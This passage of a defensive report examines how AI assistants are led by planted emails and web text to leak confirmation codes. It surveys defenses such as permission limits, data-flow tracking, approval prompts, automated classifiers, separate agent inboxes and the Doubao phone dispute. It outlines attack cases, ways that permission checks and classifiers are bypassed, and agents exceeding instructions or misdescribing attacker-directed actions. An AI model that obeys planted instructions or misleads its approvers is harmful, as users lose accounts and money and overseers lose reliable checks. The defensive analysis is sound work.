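A simpler approach is to keep dangerous powers apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. In one session, an assistant that works unsupervised may have no more than two of these:

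- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last item is broader than Willison's condition about sending data out. It would also cover changing a password or opening a window, so the rule applies even to attacks in which no data is sent out. An assistant that needs all three must have a person approve its actions or use some other reliable check.

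Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, and the same three options apply to the hotel booking:

- **Remove A.** The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. The attacker's email never reaches the model, but a confirmation from a hotel the user has not dealt with before might not reach it either.
- **Remove B.** The assistant has no access to the inbox, which makes the task impossible.
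- **Restrict C.** The assistant may write only to trusted recipients, or must show the user each draft. It might be misled into reading the bank code, but the email to the attacker stops at the last step.

Restricting C suits this task best. The assistant can still read the confirmation code, however, and could leak it if it has any other way to send data out, such as fetching a web address.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) automates limits of this type. The system sorts tools by type of action, such as reading confidential data or sending something outside, and keeps a list of forbidden pairs. Once the assistant has taken one action in a pair, the software blocks the other for the rest of the session. The system also forbids some longer sequences, to catch an attacker who adds a step in between, such as copying the data to a file before sending it.

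Muruaga tested the system by assuming the attack on the model had already worked and inserting the attacker's action after the assistant's first legitimate step. Without the limits, attacks that sent data or money to an outsider succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark, and attacks that changed a bank password succeeded 87.5 percent of the time. With the limits, none of these attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated user could approve some of the blocked actions.

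The lists were short, with three to nine forbidden pairs for each set of tools and at most eight longer sequences. But they have to be complete. On another benchmark, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 percent. Even with the full list in place, 60.4 percent of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded on that benchmark.

Permission systems can also put a tool in the wrong category. In AgentDojo's office tasks, 30 percent of attacks that created a calendar event got past the limits, because the software classed creating an event as ordinary writing. Miggo's attack on Gemini leaked data through a new calendar event, so for some purposes creating an event should count as sending.

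The main difficulty with this approach is that some tasks require the combination of permissions it is meant to prevent. To forward a hotel booking, the assistant must read private mail and send part of it to someone else. Muruaga's system allows an exception for a combination the user's task requires, if it is set before the session starts. The limit on that combination then gives no protection during the session, so a confirmation code in the mailbox is safe only if another rule restricts the recipient or the messages the assistant may open.

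*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a finer rule, which blocks an email only if both untrusted text and sensitive data have influenced it. In five trials, the rule stopped every theft and allowed every legitimate email. But it would probably also block the booking, because the assistant reads the attacker's email in the same search.

Per-session limits also depend on how a session is defined. Muruaga's system does not stop an attack that reads a secret in one session and sends it in another. An attacker's text can last from one Gemini conversation to the next through saved memory and scheduled tasks. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore treat a session as over only when the assistant's context, memory and temporary files are gone.

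| Design | What the misled assistant can read | Where the theft stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail connector | Everything in the mailbox | Nowhere, once the model is misled | The attacker gets the code |
| Progent, with narrow rules | The booking and the attacker's email | When the assistant tries to open the bank's message | Ana receives a false booking |
| MiniScope | Everything in the mailbox | Nowhere, because the task needs to read and send | The attacker gets the code |
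| CaMeL | The booking and the attacker's email, through the quarantined model | In the plan, which has no step for finding a code | Ana receives the wrong message |
| Rule of Two, with restricted sending | Everything in the mailbox | When the assistant tries to email the attacker | The code leaves by a route the restriction misses |

### When the assistant needs the code

The assistant doesn't need the bank code to forward a booking, so the safest design never lets the assistant open it. But a ban on opening codes does not work if the user asks the assistant to sign in to the hotel's website and change the arrival time, and the website emails a code. The assistant then has a good reason to read that code and send it to the website.

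Under the Rule of Two, this session has all three powers and needs supervision. Progent could allow the assistant to open the latest message from the hotel's website and submit the code on that site, but only if the assistant signs in through a text-based tool, because Progent does not yet cover assistants that click and type on a screen. SOPGuard would interrupt even a legitimate sign-in, because it would label the code as coming from the mail site.

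A better label would record who issued the code. The rule would then be that a code may go only to the site that issued it. Let *c* be a code and *d* the site where the assistant is about to enter it. The software allows this only if

issuer(*c*) = *d*

The assistant could enter the hotel's code only on the hotel's website. This rule would have stopped Comet from posting a Perplexity code on Reddit and Copilot from sending a Booking.com code to ERNW's server. It would also protect a user whose assistant had landed on a look-alike site, because the software would compare the domain names exactly.

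No published permission system for AI assistants appears to apply this rule. The WebOTP format does something similar for texted codes by naming the website in the message, and passkeys build the restriction into the sign-in. CaMeL seems well suited to the rule because it already tags data with its source, but someone would have to write the policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes ToolFence, which comes close to the rule by checking where sensitive values come from before an assistant uses them.

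The software would need a reliable way to identify the issuer. Many companies send mail through outside providers or from a domain other than their website's, so requiring the sender's domain to match the website's would block some legitimate codes. A language model could match the names more flexibly, but an attacker's email might mislead it. A list of verified sending domains for each service would be safer, though someone would have to maintain it. The issuer of a texted code is harder to identify because the sender is often just a short number.

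A rule that checks only the site is also too loose, because it would let the assistant put a Slack code into a Slack message that the attacker can read. The rule should name the sign-in form as well as the site. It should also require that the assistant started the sign-in at the user's request, so that the assistant can't enter a code triggered by an attacker.

An attacker could take over an account without receiving the code. Planted text might lead the assistant to reset a password on the genuine site, enter the code there and set a new password supplied by the attacker. The code would go only to its issuer, but data-flow tracking could still catch the attack if it also checked the new password, which came from a stranger's email. A task-scoped permission could stop the attack earlier, since changing an arrival time does not require a password reset.

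Some attacks would bypass the check, including Zenity's browser program and the trick of spelling out a code through a choice of web pages. It would therefore be safer if the model never received the code. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which a separate program, the custodian, holds the user's credentials. The user approves a precise description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation. A similar custodian could wait for the hotel's code, check the issuer, enter the code and report to the model only whether the sign-in had worked. Because a confirmation code arrives during the task, this custodian would need access to the user's mail or texts, unlike SUDP's, which uses credentials it already holds. But it could be a small program with fixed rules that does not follow instructions in the messages it reads.

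Even then, the assistant would be signed in to the hotel's account and could misuse it. The user would need further rules about what it may do there and when it must sign out. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks actions one at a time and has no natural way to require that something eventually happens, such as signing out after the task.

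## User approval, and separate inboxes and phone numbers for assistants

Permission systems need someone to write rules for each kind of task. Two other defenses don't require those rules or a way to recognize an attack. The first is an approval prompt, where the user must confirm an action before the assistant takes it. The second is to give the assistant its own email address and phone number, so that codes for the user's accounts never reach it. Some companies are already replacing approval prompts with automated checks because users approve almost everything.

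### When assistants ask and when they hand over

Assistants typically ask for the user's approval before taking actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's browser agent Operator, released in January 2025, asked before it placed an order or sent an email. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, makes a plan for tasks such as shopping or sending email and goes ahead once the user authorizes it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). A separate agent called Sentinel helps stop Muse from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved.

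Operator handed control back to the user to type passwords and payment details into the page. This keeps a password away from the model, but an assistant that can read the user's inbox can still read a confirmation code sent to it. The user also has to check which site the assistant has opened, because in Guardio's test Comet followed a phishing link and then asked for bank credentials.

Some newer products ask for approval less often. OpenAI's Dots, which are always-on agents in ChatGPT, may answer an email without approval if automated checks find that the reply and its recipients match the original message. Users can ask for a draft instead, according to Sharma's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses* (2026). In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that automated checks would replace approval prompts by default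 in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Parkinson and colleagues argue that narrow permissions shift the burden to users, who are likely to approve broad increases in an agent's powers to get on with their work. They cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of prompts. That figure comes from one sentence in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size, period or method. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97 percent.

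Neither figure shows how often users approve something dangerous. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *a* the approval rate for safe prompts and *b* the approval rate for dangerous ones. The overall rate is

(1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

Even a careful user of a well-behaved agent would approve nearly every prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, refusing all the dangerous ones lowers a user's overall approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

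Anthropic has better evidence that approval becomes a habit. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

To measure *b* directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so an attacker would do best to make a dangerous request late in a long session.

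Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model checks each action, and it blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so the testers added almost nothing to the automated check. But the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and a shell command is harder to judge than the recipient of an email. Anthropic also used the result to justify removing the prompts. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading repetitive technical prompts, but weaker evidence about how they answer an occasional question, such as whether to send a bank code to a stranger.

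In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might likewise treat a request to "sort out my hotel account" as consent to a password reset. Anthropic advised against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

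Trajectory Labs later made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. This shows little about how well the check itself works, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, and attackers who adapt to their target usually do better.

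### Who writes what the user approves

An approval prompt is reliable only if it describes the action accurately. Suppose an attacker is influencing the assistant that should forward a hotel booking to Ana. If the assistant writes the prompt, it could ask to "share the hotel booking" when the message contains the bank code and is addressed to the attacker. Zoho's *The security model for AI agent email* warns that a compromised agent may give plausible explanations for actions an attacker directed.

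Anthropic met the same problem when it built its automated check, a classifier that receives only the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". It also removes the web pages and files that Claude has read, where an attacker could have planted text. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far.

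An approval prompt shown to the user could follow the same principle. Ordinary software would fill in the exact recipient, the full text and the destination site from the action the assistant is about to take, and the assistant could not edit them. The user in the hotel example would then see the attacker's address and the bank code.

That still leaves out where the address came from. Anthropic accepts a similar gap in its classifier, which cannot tell whether Claude found a job number in a search or made it up. An unfamiliar address may look the same whether it came from the user's contacts or a stranger's email, so a good prompt would state the source, and data-flow tracking could supply it. Zoho recommends showing the action, its context and the reason for the question in one place, because people will approve without reading if they have to reconstruct the context.

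An accurate approval prompt helps only if it covers the harmful step. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked even though the extension was set to ask before acting.

### Predicting the user's decision

If people tire of prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a travel service, choosing to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five questions the assistant asked for data it didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

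Participants were less willing to share financial data than any other kind. They chose "always share" for 22.2 percent of financial requests, compared with 55.6 percent of entertainment requests. When they wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. Only 18.7 percent of participants made the appropriate choice for at least 90 percent of the data types they saw.

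Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combines a language model, which sees the user's earlier decisions, with a method that finds users who made similar choices. It matched users' decisions 85.1 percent of the time. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent. For a user with 20 decisions a day, that would mean

20 × (1 − 0.944) ≈ 1.1 errors a day

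if the predictor could answer every request that well. But it was that confident about only 25.9 percent of requests, or roughly five of the 20. It would make an error on those about every three or four days, and the user would still have to decide the other 15. If it answered all 20, it would make about three errors a day.

These accuracies measure agreement with the user, even when the user was mistaken. They also cover only the firm answers, "always" and "never". More than half of all answers applied to one occasion only, which suggests that people often want to be asked again. Of the firm answers, 69 percent were to share, so a program that always shared would have scored 69 percent. The predictor scored 66.9 percent without any of a user's decisions, and reached 77.7 percent after the user had answered one to four questions.

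### Why an average error rate suits codes badly

An average treats every error alike, but wrongly sharing a music preference does little harm and wrongly sharing a code can cost the user an account. Let *p* be the chance that a decision to share is right, *I* the cost of interrupting the user and *L* the cost of sharing wrongly. If the user would have decided correctly, sharing without asking is worthwhile only when

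(1 − *p*) × *L* < *I*

With *p* = 0.944, *L* must be less than about 18 times *I*. If an interruption takes ten seconds of the user's time, the mistake must take no more than three minutes. Jane Manchun Wong, one of the luckier victims, needed 5 to 10 minutes to recover her Instagram account.

The predictor was also less accurate on the data that matters most here, at 76.4 percent for requests involving SMS and 59.1 percent for payment details. Most of its mistakes on payment details were refusals, which are safer than wrongly sharing them. Participants disagreed more about account credentials than almost anything else, splitting nearly evenly between sharing and refusing, so other people's choices are a poor way to predict what a given user wants.

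The main difficulty would remain even with a better predictor, because the user's history records the request, the type of data, the tool and the decision, but not who will receive an email. The same person may rightly let an assistant enter a code on a hotel's website but never want it to send that code to a stranger. An attacker can also look for a request that resembles those the user usually allows.

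Wu and colleagues present the predictor as a proof of concept and suggest leaving out the types of data on which people disagree. Confirmation codes are one of those types. Users could tolerate being asked about codes every time if software handled the harmless requests, because they would see fewer prompts and might read them. For some payments, the law requires the payer's confirmation anyway.

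### Assistants with their own addresses

Giving an assistant a separate email address removes many of these decisions, because the assistant can't leak codes that it doesn't receive. Several consumer assistants gained one in late 2026. xAI's Grok Bot was offering addresses by 9 October. Meta's Muse also has one, and *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains that users can share specific messages with Muse without giving it access to their whole inbox.

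OpenAI announced email addresses for its Dots on 8 December, first for Pro and Business subscribers. A user can forward a contract to a Dot or copy it on a discussion about a meeting time. The Dot sees only the messages and attachments people share with it, and only its owner can assign it tasks by email. *ChatGPT Dots Just Got Their Own Email Addresses* (Quintet, 2026) reports that a Dot cannot start an email to anyone but its owner or act on other people's replies.

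Other companies sell addresses to developers who build their own agents. In April 2026 Nylas (2026) released a test version of Agent Accounts, which give an agent a working mailbox and calendar "instead of access to a human's inbox". Cloudflare has released a public beta of an email service for agents. *Cloudflare Email Service*, by Gauvin and Falcão, mentions account verification among the uses developers were building.

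MailSlurp offers agents email addresses and real phone numbers that can receive confirmation codes. The start-up Inkbox also offers iMessage and an internet address, according to Y Combinator's *Give your AI agents email, phone, iMessage and an internet address*. AgentPhone gives each agent a number for messages and calls. Agents need one because they otherwise "lack identity", according to Y Combinator's *Phone Numbers for AI Agents*.

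### What a separate inbox protects

If an attacker requests a password reset for the user's bank account, the bank sends the code to the user's inbox or phone. An assistant with only its own address can't read the code, even if a planted instruction has misled it. This protection doesn't depend on the model, a filter or the user's attention, and it covers codes in subject lines, message bodies and links.

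The drawback is that the assistant can't work in the user's existing inbox. It can't search old mail for the hotel booking, notice an urgent message or clear out newsletters. The user has to find the booking and forward it. A Dot can write only to its owner and the people already on a message, so the user would also have to copy Ana in, and she would then have the booking before the Dot did anything. Quintet notes that when someone adds new information to a discussion, the user must forward that too.

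The separation is also easy to undo. MailSlurp lets customers connect an existing Gmail or Outlook inbox instead of using a new address, and ChatGPT can still connect to Gmail. Giving an assistant its own address doesn't reduce the exposure if the assistant is also connected to the user's mail. Automatically forwarding all the user's mail to the assistant would also undo the separation, as would giving it notification access or screen control on the user's phone.

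A forwarded message can still carry planted instructions to the assistant. The attacker then has access to less, but OpenAI's check on replies might not help if the attacker is on the message, because a reply to the attacker would match the original recipients. The user should therefore share only messages whose contents everyone on them may see, and keep other secrets where the assistant can't read them.

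### Accounts registered to the assistant

A separate inbox protects accounts registered to the user's address. Some providers also want assistants to register their own accounts, which send their codes to the assistant. The announcement of Grok Bot's address, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Grok Bot just got its own email address*, lists signing up for services first among the address's uses. Telnyx (2026), which sells phone and messaging services, provides an inbox to any agent that signs up without an email address. The agent reads its magic link there and receives a key to the service, with no person involved.

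The inbox then becomes the way into those accounts. AgentMail, which runs the mailboxes for Telnyx, says an agent needs email to receive messages such as verification codes, password resets and payment confirmations. Barraclough, writing on Nylas's website, calls the inbox "a credential store" and names account recovery as one of its uses.

| Arrangement | Where reset codes go | Can the assistant read them? |
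|---|---|---|
| The account uses the user's address, and the assistant has only its own inbox | The user's inbox | Only if the user forwards them |
| The account uses the user's address, and the assistant has a connector to that inbox | The user's inbox | Yes |
| The account uses the assistant's address | The assistant's inbox | Yes |

In the last arrangement, an attacker who knows the assistant's address could steal a reset code as they could from a connected Gmail account. The attacker would gain less, because the user's bank and personal email are elsewhere. But an account at a travel site may hold a saved card and passport details, and an attacker with the key to a service like Telnyx's could run up charges.

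Zoho recommends a list of approved senders for each task. The assistant can store messages from anyone else but doesn't act on them, so it wouldn't follow a stranger's instructions. As with the trusted senders in the Rule of Two, someone has to add each new service to the list before the assistant can act on its messages.

An agent can create its own AgentMail mailbox, but it can email only its owner until the owner enters a six-digit code that AgentMail sends them. An assistant connected to the owner's inbox could read the code and approve itself. A Dot can get an AgentMail address in about a minute, according to the company. OpenAI's limits on whom a Dot may email might not apply to an address from another company.

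The user can also lose access to an account without any attack. If the service has only the assistant's email address on file, and the user cancels the assistant or its provider shuts down, the reset link may go to a mailbox that the user can't open. Phone companies also reassign numbers that customers give up, so the next holder may receive the codes.

Where a service allows it, it is safer to register the assistant's address for routine messages and sign-in codes, and the user's own address for recovery. The assistant could then use the account, and the user could still regain control of it. The service would have to require the user to confirm any change to the recovery address from the existing one, or a misled assistant could replace it.

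## The Doubao phone and the Chinese apps that blocked it

The Nubia M153, a phone that went on sale in China on 1 December 2025, had an AI assistant built into its operating system. The phone maker ZTE developed it with ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the assistant, Doubao. Doubao could open apps and tap and type as the owner would, so it worked inside the user's accounts, unlike an assistant with its own inbox. Within a week, the messaging app WeChat, the shopping site Taobao and two large state banks were warning users, logging them out or refusing to let them sign in. ByteDance then withdrew the assistant from financial apps. When a second Doubao phone came out in September 2026, the operators of more than 150 apps formally refused to let the assistant use them.

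### What INJECT_EVENTS allows

When someone touches the screen, Android creates an event, a record of where and when the touch happened, and sends it to the app on display. The INJECT_EVENTS permission lets software create such events itself, so the app receives a tap or keystroke much as if the owner had made it. Reading the screen is a separate ability, though press reports usually attribute both abilities to this permission.

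Phone makers normally keep the INJECT_EVENTS permission for their own components, and a downloaded app can't get it by asking the user. ZTE gave it to Doubao, according to *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, a report by Lv, Li and Zheng for the business news service Yicai. One technician told them that the assistant was "essentially set up as part of the operating system".

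The assistant therefore didn't need an app's cooperation. For each step of a task, it sent an image of the screen to ByteDance's servers, where a model chose the next action. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) contrasts this with Samsung's Galaxy S26, whose assistant mainly uses interfaces that app developers have agreed to open.

Sacks writes that banks could not distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. A bank's server receives only what the app reports, which in this case is a familiar phone, a valid sign-in and a tap on the transfer button. A texted code adds little protection because it arrives on the phone that the assistant is operating. A fingerprint check is stronger because the assistant cannot supply a fingerprint, but it proves only that the owner was present, not that the owner checked the payee.

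### The first three weeks

- **1 December 2025.** The M153 went on sale for 3,499 yuan (about $495), mainly to developers and people in the industry. On the same day, a Chinese cloud-computing standards committee published guidelines under which AI agents must not get around an app's verification by imitating the user.
- **2 and 3 December.** Users reported that WeChat logged them out after Doubao tried to operate it, citing an abnormality in the "login environment". Lv and colleagues date the logouts to 3 December. 深眸财经 (2026), in *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间*, a Chinese business commentary, puts the first reports a day earlier and adds that WeChat briefly froze some accounts.
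- **4 December.** Yicai reported that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were telling users to turn the assistant off before continuing.
- **6 December.** Taobao and other Alibaba apps were rejecting logins from the phone, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). The game Honor of Kings could reportedly detect when an AI was in control.
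- **By 19 December.** Alipay, China's other big payment app besides WeChat, was also showing warnings. ByteDance had restricted what the assistant could do in finance, reward schemes and games, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

The WeChat team said it had taken no specific action and users might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible for the first few days, because a system designed to catch bots could react to simulated taps even if nobody at Tencent, WeChat's owner, had targeted Doubao. Tencent's opposition later became deliberate. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, publicly questioned the safety of sending users' screens to the cloud, according to *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026), a commentary on the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

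Doubao's team denied any hacking. It said that users had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, that it would not make payments or verify identity for them, and that it did not store screen content in the cloud for training. Within these limits, the assistant could still open a bank's app and read the balance until ByteDance withdrew the financial functions.

### What fraud controls can detect

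A single simulated tap may look like a real one, but a whole session is easier to recognize. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist at Singapore Polytechnic, says that simulated taps leave patterns which platforms interpret as bot activity. Banks keep their exact rules secret, but fraud controls commonly combine signals like these:

| Signal | What the bank looks at | Likely effect of an assistant |
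|---|---|---|
| Device | Phone model, and whether the customer has used this phone before | None, because it is the owner's phone |
| Location and network | Whether the customer is somewhere familiar | None |
| Other software | Screen sharing, remote control or accessibility tools | Can resemble a criminal controlling the phone remotely |
| Touch and movement | Typing rhythm, the path of a swipe, small movements of the hand | Taps arrive without the usual variation |
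| Pace | Time on each screen and the route through the app | Pauses while the model works, then direct steps |
| Payment | Payee, amount and time | Normal, unless the assistant is mistaken or misled |

These controls can miss an attack when a planted message has misled the assistant, because the phone and location are still familiar. The assistant's touch pattern may also set off a false alarm when it is doing exactly what the owner asked.

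Banks can't solve this by learning to tolerate software that taps, because malware taps too. Let *f* be the share of banking sessions in which a criminal's software operates the app, and *g* the share in which an assistant does so for the owner. Suppose the bank detects all such sessions and never mistakes a person for software. The chance that a flagged session is criminal is then

*f* / (*f* + *g*)

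With no assistants in use, *g* is zero and every flagged session is criminal. If criminals operate 1 session in 100,000 and assistants operate 1 in 100, only about 0.1 percent of flagged sessions are criminal. These figures are invented, but any widely used assistant would weaken the signal unless the bank could tell it from malware some other way.

In December 2025 some apps may have used the cruder method of blocking the whole phone model. Pandaily reports that Alibaba's apps rejected logins even when users opened them by hand, so those apps had probably recognized the phone or its software, not the assistant's behavior. The first production run was only about 30,000 phones, so blocking them all would have turned away few users.

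### Fraud or lost traffic?

In *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026), an official at a commercial bank in eastern China told the financial news service Jwview (中新经纬) that the reasons for refusing Doubao were the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and unclear liability. An assistant that records the screen can also pick up notifications and private chats unrelated to the task. Liu Xingliang, who heads an internet research institute, added that a user can repeat most actions after a wrong tap but often cannot recall a transfer. If the assistant pays the wrong person, the bank's records show an ordinary payment from the customer's phone, but the customer can truthfully deny making it. Who must bear the loss depends on payment law.

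Some evidence suggests the data risk was real. Sacks describes a widely shared video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. If the video was accurate, anyone who took over that account could have seen the balance without touching the phone. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance processed screen images in the cloud but did not store them. Both reports could be true, because the balance could appear in the text of a synced conversation even if the image was not stored.

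Researchers at the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, also cited by Sacks, examined six phones with AI agents and found that the assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones left the accessibility permission on after the assistant had finished hailing a ride.

The assistant also makes mistakes often enough to concern a bank. At the launch of the second phone, the makers said it succeeded at just over 80 percent of tasks they had chosen themselves. When it fails, it has usually got stuck rather than sent money to a stranger, but a bank still has reason to want fewer failures. However, press coverage of the dispute names no customer who lost money through Doubao, so the banks' case rests on what the assistant could access and the mistakes it could make there.

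Doubao's defenders saw the blocking as companies protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". A user whose assistant orders dinner doesn't open the delivery app, see its advertisements or browse its other offers. In September 2026, two lawyers at a Fudan University symposium said commercial interest was the most practical reason for blocking assistants and security was often only the public reason, according to another Yicai report, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026).

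The list of apps that refused the second phone gives this view some support. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), a reprint of an article from the news site The Paper, breaks down the 155 apps by owner:

| Owner | Apps that refused |
|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 |
| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 |
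| Others, including banks and phone networks | 34 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan, which all compete with ByteDance for users' attention or spending, account for 74 percent of the list. The chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which also refused, compete with Doubao mainly for users. Alipay and Meituan evidently don't object to every assistant. Both refused Doubao, yet the commentary in 深眸财经 lists them among the first partners of the STEPX Neo, a rival phone with a built-in agent. They may have offered STEPX a controlled interface instead of letting its assistant tap through their apps, which would be a sound security reason for treating the two phones differently.

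The security explanation is most convincing for the banks and least convincing for the chatbots. A customer who pays through an assistant is still the bank's customer, so the bank loses little traffic, and it would be drawn into any dispute over a mistaken transfer. WeChat and Alipay handle both payments and enormous traffic, so either security or protecting their traffic could explain their refusal. Speakers at the Fudan symposium similarly wanted apps to be open to assistants in general, with restrictions for finance and other high-stakes transactions.

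### The second phone and its consent protocol

The second Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026. It starts at 5,999 yuan, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026). *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that ByteDance now offers the function that operates the phone only as a beta. For sensitive actions such as payments, the owner confirms their identity on a key with a fingerprint reader.

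ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets app developers allow the assistant, refuse it, or forbid particular actions such as taking screenshots, typing or deleting content, according to *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* in Securities Times (证券时报). For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and others whose developers had agreed. Since 14 October, it has been gradually expanding to any app whose developer has not refused.

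This changes what a developer's silence means. Let O stand for the assistant operating an app, U for the user's consent, A for the developer's agreement and R for the developer's refusal. The rule for the first 30 days was

O ⇐ U ∧ A

and the rule ByteDance is now phasing in is

O ⇐ U ∧ ¬R

where ¬R means that the developer has not refused. Large companies can easily send in a refusal. A small bank or local clinic that has never heard of SAEP may find that the assistant can operate its app.

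Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Merchants Bank and Alipay are among the companies that refused. The ride-hailing service Cao Cao was one of the few that had agreed by the launch. Owners can still use the refusing companies' apps by hand, whereas in December 2025 some apps shut them out altogether.

But SAEP binds only the assistant, and apps can still react to the phone. In September, Honor of Kings logged out some NaviX Ultra owners or warned them of an abnormal environment, according to *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026), also from Yicai. Doubao was not supposed to operate the game under the rules of the 30-day period.

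A bank's refusal covers only what happens inside its own app, so it also does not protect the bank's confirmation codes. These arrive in the phone's messaging app, which is presumably one of the built-in apps that Doubao may operate. An attacker who misled the assistant would still need a way to get the code off the phone, and nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack on this phone.

### Must both the user and the app consent?

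Chinese lawyers call this question "dual authorisation". Most speakers at the Fudan symposium treated an assistant as the user's tool and thought it didn't need the app's permission for everyday tasks. They cited a US appeals court that had lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped on Amazon for its users. By their account, the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one visiting the site. The standards committee's guidelines of December 2025 suggest that an assistant does need the app's permission, at least where the app has set up a verification step. The European Commission's order to Google concerns access to Android's features.

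China's industry ministry moved toward dual authorisation on 6 November 2026 with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. The ministry wants to encourage app developers to declare whether they consent to agents using their apps, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). Encouraging declarations is weaker than banning agents from operating apps without consent, and it leaves open how an assistant should treat a developer who declares nothing.

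The notice sets firmer rules for the devices. Before a phone can get a network licence, it must pass tests of how well the agent works with it, an assessment of fraud risks and an evaluation of its anti-fraud features, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Manufacturers must report major changes to the ministry and have the device retested when required. By late September the government had approved four more phones, three from Honor and the STEPX Neo, according to Yicai's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). Banks will find it harder to block whole models as their customers buy these phones.

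The ministry also says that each agent should have a unique identity code. This could help with the problem that INJECT_EVENTS created, because the phone's software can identify the taps it simulated even when the bank cannot. The bank official quoted by 中新经纬 wants a simulated tap on a payment button to require a fingerprint, face or voice check, or a hardware key. A bank could enforce this itself only if the phone marked each simulated tap with the agent's code, in a form that malware could not forge or remove.

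## Bank authentication rules and payments made by AI agents

Europe already has a rule similar to the fingerprint check that a Chinese bank official wanted for Doubao's payments. The rule, called strong customer authentication, requires a payer to prove identity with two independent elements and ties approval of each online payment to a specific amount and payee. It assumes that a person reads the bank's message before approving, but an assistant that has the password and can read texts may pass the check by itself. If a planted email misled the assistant into making the payment, it is not entirely clear under European, British or US law who bears the loss.

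### Two elements and a code for one payment

The requirement comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and technical standards that took effect in September 2019 give the details. The UK kept much the same rules when it left the EU. The two elements must come from different categories: something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone or SIM card) or is (a fingerprint). The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the standards, accepts a texted code as evidence that the payer has the SIM card.

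The elements must also be independent, so that stealing one does not give a thief the other. When both pass through the same phone, the bank has to limit the damage someone could do by tampering with the phone.

When the payer supplies both elements, this produces an authentication code, which may be a number the payer types or a signature the banking app sends without the payer seeing it. Each code works only once, and the bank must block access, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed attempts in a row.

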